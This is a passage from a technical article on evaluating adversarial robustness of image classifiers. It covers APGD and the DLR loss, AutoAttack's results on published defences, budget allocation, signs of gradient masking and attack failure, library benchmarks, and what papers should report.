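After halving the step size, APGD continues from the best point found so far. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the step size can fall from 2ε to ε/64 by step 93. A loop like BIM's in the three-pixel example would meet the first condition, because only half of its steps raise the loss.

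Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, using the same number of steps for each. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

Targeted APGD uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its untargeted form is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

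where the maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are (8, 5, 2, 1) and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so a defence cannot make this gradient vanish by scaling up its logits.

The targeted form replaces the highest wrong logit with the target class's logit, and z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without the second change, an attack on the class ranked third would have a constant loss of −1 while the image was correctly classified, so its gradient would be zero. Like MultiTargeted, targeted APGD tries wrong classes one at a time, starting with those with the highest logits.

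FAB searches for the smallest successful change. Square Attack changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps the changes that improve its loss. It uses no gradients, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

### How far published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. The measured accuracy of two of Wang and Zhang's networks fell by 29 and 40 points.

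The table shows accuracy for four of the networks. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the loss very uneven.

| Network | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
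| Feature Scatter | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a percentage point of each other. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB fooled the network on no images, while Square Attack fooled it on most. Across all 49 networks, targeted APGD was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four attacks, but each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some network.

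AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also treats it as a standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, convergence checks and variety of attacks. But *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving", partly because even TRADES networks can mask their gradients under some training settings. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

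### Dividing 1,000 gradients

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 gradients per image on a ten-class network. The table shows four ways to spend them.

| Plan | Runs | Steps per run | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long run | 1 | 1,000 | True label |
| Restarts | 10 | 100 | True label |
| Many short runs | 50 | 20 | True label |
| Targets | 10 | 100 | True label once, then each wrong class once |

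The last plan is the best default for robust networks and matches the first two attacks in AutoAttack. One long run with a fixed step size wastes steps. Croce and Hein tried seven fixed step sizes in 1,000-step runs of PGD with momentum, and the loss always levelled off below the value that APGD reached. Many short runs may stop too early, and on Mądry's MNIST network, extra steps lowered accuracy more per gradient computed than extra starts did.

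The choice between restarts and targets is closer. Croce and Hein ran APGD with the DLR loss, using either five random starts or nine targets. Targets gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks, by 0.4 to 12.5 points, but restarts did better on most MNIST networks. The comparison favours targets because they used 900 gradients and restarts used only 500. When Gowal compared the two with equal computation, targets were only about half a point better on CIFAR-10, so much of their advantage on ordinary robust networks may come from the extra computation.

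*Less is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measures what each part of AutoAttack adds. It attacks 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on three robust networks and one k-winners-take-all network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives success rates without random starts, and its last column counts forward and backward passes together.

| Attacks run | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT | k-winners-take-all | Average passes per image, WideResNet |
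|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% | 196 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

On the robust networks, the first 1,000 gradients were enough to find almost everything the full test found. Random starts changed the final success rate by at most 0.1 points on these networks. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack added 10.9 points, so leaving it out is safe only if the gradients are reliable.

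Many images do not need all 1,000 gradients. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network classifies 87.1% of clean images correctly and 44.8% after the first 100 steps. If the evaluator skips every image that the network already gets wrong, the average cost is at most

0.871 × 100 + 0.448 × 900 ≈ 490 gradients.

The 510 gradients saved per image would allow about 1,150 more on each image that survives. In Adaptive Auto Attack, Liu and colleagues go further and drop images with a low loss. In tests on five defended networks, the images that an attack eventually fooled tended to be in the top 60% by loss after 100 steps, and in the top 5% or higher later on, so loss is usually a good guide to which images should get the remaining gradients.

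### Signs that an attack has failed

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks, most of which compare the attack with one that should be weaker.

**A single-step attack should not beat an iterative one.** An iterative attack can take FGSM's step first, so it can find every adversarial example that FGSM finds. If it does worse, its settings or code are probably at fault, as in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests, where the steps were too short. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a critique of the defence Sabre, includes a reply from Sabre's designers, who argued that iterative attacks would pass this check only if they stopped perturbing images that the network already got wrong. But an attack that finds an adversarial example and then loses it has a bug, which does not make the network more robust.

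If measured accuracy at a very large budget is higher than the true robust accuracy could be, the attack must be missing adversarial examples. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same shade of grey. The network must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy is at most 10% on a balanced ten-class test set. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, and true robust accuracy is zero.

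**More steps or a new seed can change the result.** Carlini's group recommend doubling the number of steps to confirm that the attack's success rate does not rise. Average accuracy can hide differences between seeds. Suppose one seed fools the network on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another on images 11 to 60. Accuracy is 50% under either seed alone, but only 40% of the images withstand both. The evaluator should therefore count an image as fooled if any seed fools it, instead of reporting the run with the lowest accuracy.

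**If transferred or gradient-free attacks beat white-box ones, this suggests gradient masking**, because a white-box attacker could use those attacks too. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by rewarding correct guesses. On a small network, this raised accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%. But adversarial examples made on ordinarily trained networks still fooled these classifiers, so the training had mainly made such examples harder to find with gradients.

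Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of advice into six automatic tests.

| Sign of failure | Suggested repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | Approximate the derivative of the faulty component |
| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, within a tiny distance | Average the gradient over random noise |
| The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different point | Return the best point found |
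| The best loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The example fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The third problem affected the PGD code in four popular libraries. Pintor's team tested the repairs on defences whose evaluations were already known to be flawed, using 100 images for each. The table gives the defences' accuracy.

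| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |

Neither loss is reliable alone. Cross-entropy fails on distillation because the gradients vanish. DLR fails on the detector because the attack cannot avoid rejection. On the last two defences, both versions of APGD missed adversarial examples that the repaired attack found by averaging gradients over noise.

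The team also ran APGD without a perturbation limit on six other robust networks, five of them from RobustBench. It failed on two to ten of the ten images tested per network, and the team concluded that the published evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because the failures prove that APGD can get stuck but don't show how many adversarial examples it misses at 8/255.

### Comparing attacks and their code

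*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Each implementation could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 gradients. The optimality score compares the perturbations an attack finds with the smallest that any of the attacks found, and an attack that always matches the smallest scores 100%. Attacks designed for a fixed perturbation budget had to search for the smallest budget at which they succeeded.

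| Attack on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Source of the code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | Original authors | 97.6% |
| APGD | Original authors | 97.5% |
| BIM | Foolbox | 94.6% |
| APGD | ART | 77.5% |
| FGSM | Several libraries | 62.9% |

The same attack scored 20 points lower in the ART library than in the original code. Cinà and colleagues found that ART used five random starts by default instead of one, so the attack ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. Under ℓ1, the score fell from 90.9% to about 26%. The extra starts would lower the score less in a test at a single budget.

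On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 39.1% in the original code, which used cross-entropy loss, and 97% in the AdvLib library, which used DLR loss. The loss may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10. No attack reached 100%, which supports using several attacks together.

Newer attacks are designed to get the benefits of such a combination from one method. The Probability Margin Attack from Xie and colleagues uses the probability-based loss described earlier. Like margin decomposition, it follows only one part of its loss at first, in this case for the first quarter of its steps. Its step size falls smoothly from 2ε towards zero during that quarter, then resets and falls the same way over the remaining steps. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack on the margins of individual wrong classes matched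 AutoAttack's estimates with a standard optimiser and no restarts.

### A differentiable network that resisted AutoAttack

Gradient masking often comes from a component that blocks gradients, such as image compression. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced it without such a component. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, kept the classifier's weights fixed, and adversarially trained the denoiser for at most one epoch with a very low learning rate. The combined network was fully differentiable and had a direct connection that normally helps gradients pass through.

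PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points, and APGD and FAB did little better. An attack that replaced the misleading derivatives with an approximation succeeded on nearly every image. Square Attack was partly effective against a single network, but not when the defence chose at random among three such networks for each prediction. When its classifiers were adversarially trained, this random ensemble had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack designed for the ensemble.

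AutoAttack prints a warning when a defence is random and points users to a version made for such defences. That version contains only gradient attacks, so it does not help when gradients are also masked. RobustBench does not accept random defences, but someone testing a new one could easily miss AutoAttack's warning. A standard set of attacks is therefore not enough, and Carlini's group advise evaluators to design an attack for each defence.

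### Does stronger testing cost too much?

Xie and colleagues object that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the network took to train. In tests by Melis and colleagues, the full AutoAttack set took 2,449 seconds for 1,000 small images on one GPU. At that rate, a million images would take 28 days, or about six days with only the first two attacks.

One reply is to use those two attacks on ordinary robust networks and save the full set for cases where gradient masking is suspected, as Melis's team recommend. Another is to use a more efficient attack. Adaptive Auto Attack needs about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes. Xie's team used their own efficient attack to test ImageNet networks on a million images, and found a significant gap between these results and those on the usual small test set.

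In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) reduce the computation needed for each step. They noticed that a network's internal values change little between later steps, so their attack reuses the old values where the change is small. It was stronger than existing attacks that used the same amount of computation, and adversarial training with it performed about as well as standard adversarial training while using 30% of the computation.

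Testing fewer images also reduces computation. With 1,000 random images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. That is too large to rank similar networks, but small enough to detect a defence whose accuracy is inflated by 30 points. An evaluator can therefore run a fast attack on every image, then use a random sample for the full set of attacks and an attack designed for the defence. Several of Pintor's tests need only ten images, so computation time is a weak reason to skip them.

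### What a paper should report

Carlini and colleagues ask for the threat model, the accuracy on clean images, every attack setting, and a curve of success rate against perturbation budget. The results above show which settings a reader needs in order to repeat a test:

- the norm, the budget, the range of pixel values and the exact test images
- the starting point, the number of restarts and the random seeds
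- the loss, the step rule, the number of steps and any change in step size
- the label or the rule for choosing target classes
- the library and its version, and whether the attack returns its best point or its last
- the number of forward and backward passes per image
- how the paper combines several attacks, and which images each one fooled

A name such as "PGD-20" gives only the number of steps. Even a full description can fail to reveal a bug, so Carlini's group also asks researchers to release their code and the trained weights of the exact model they tested.
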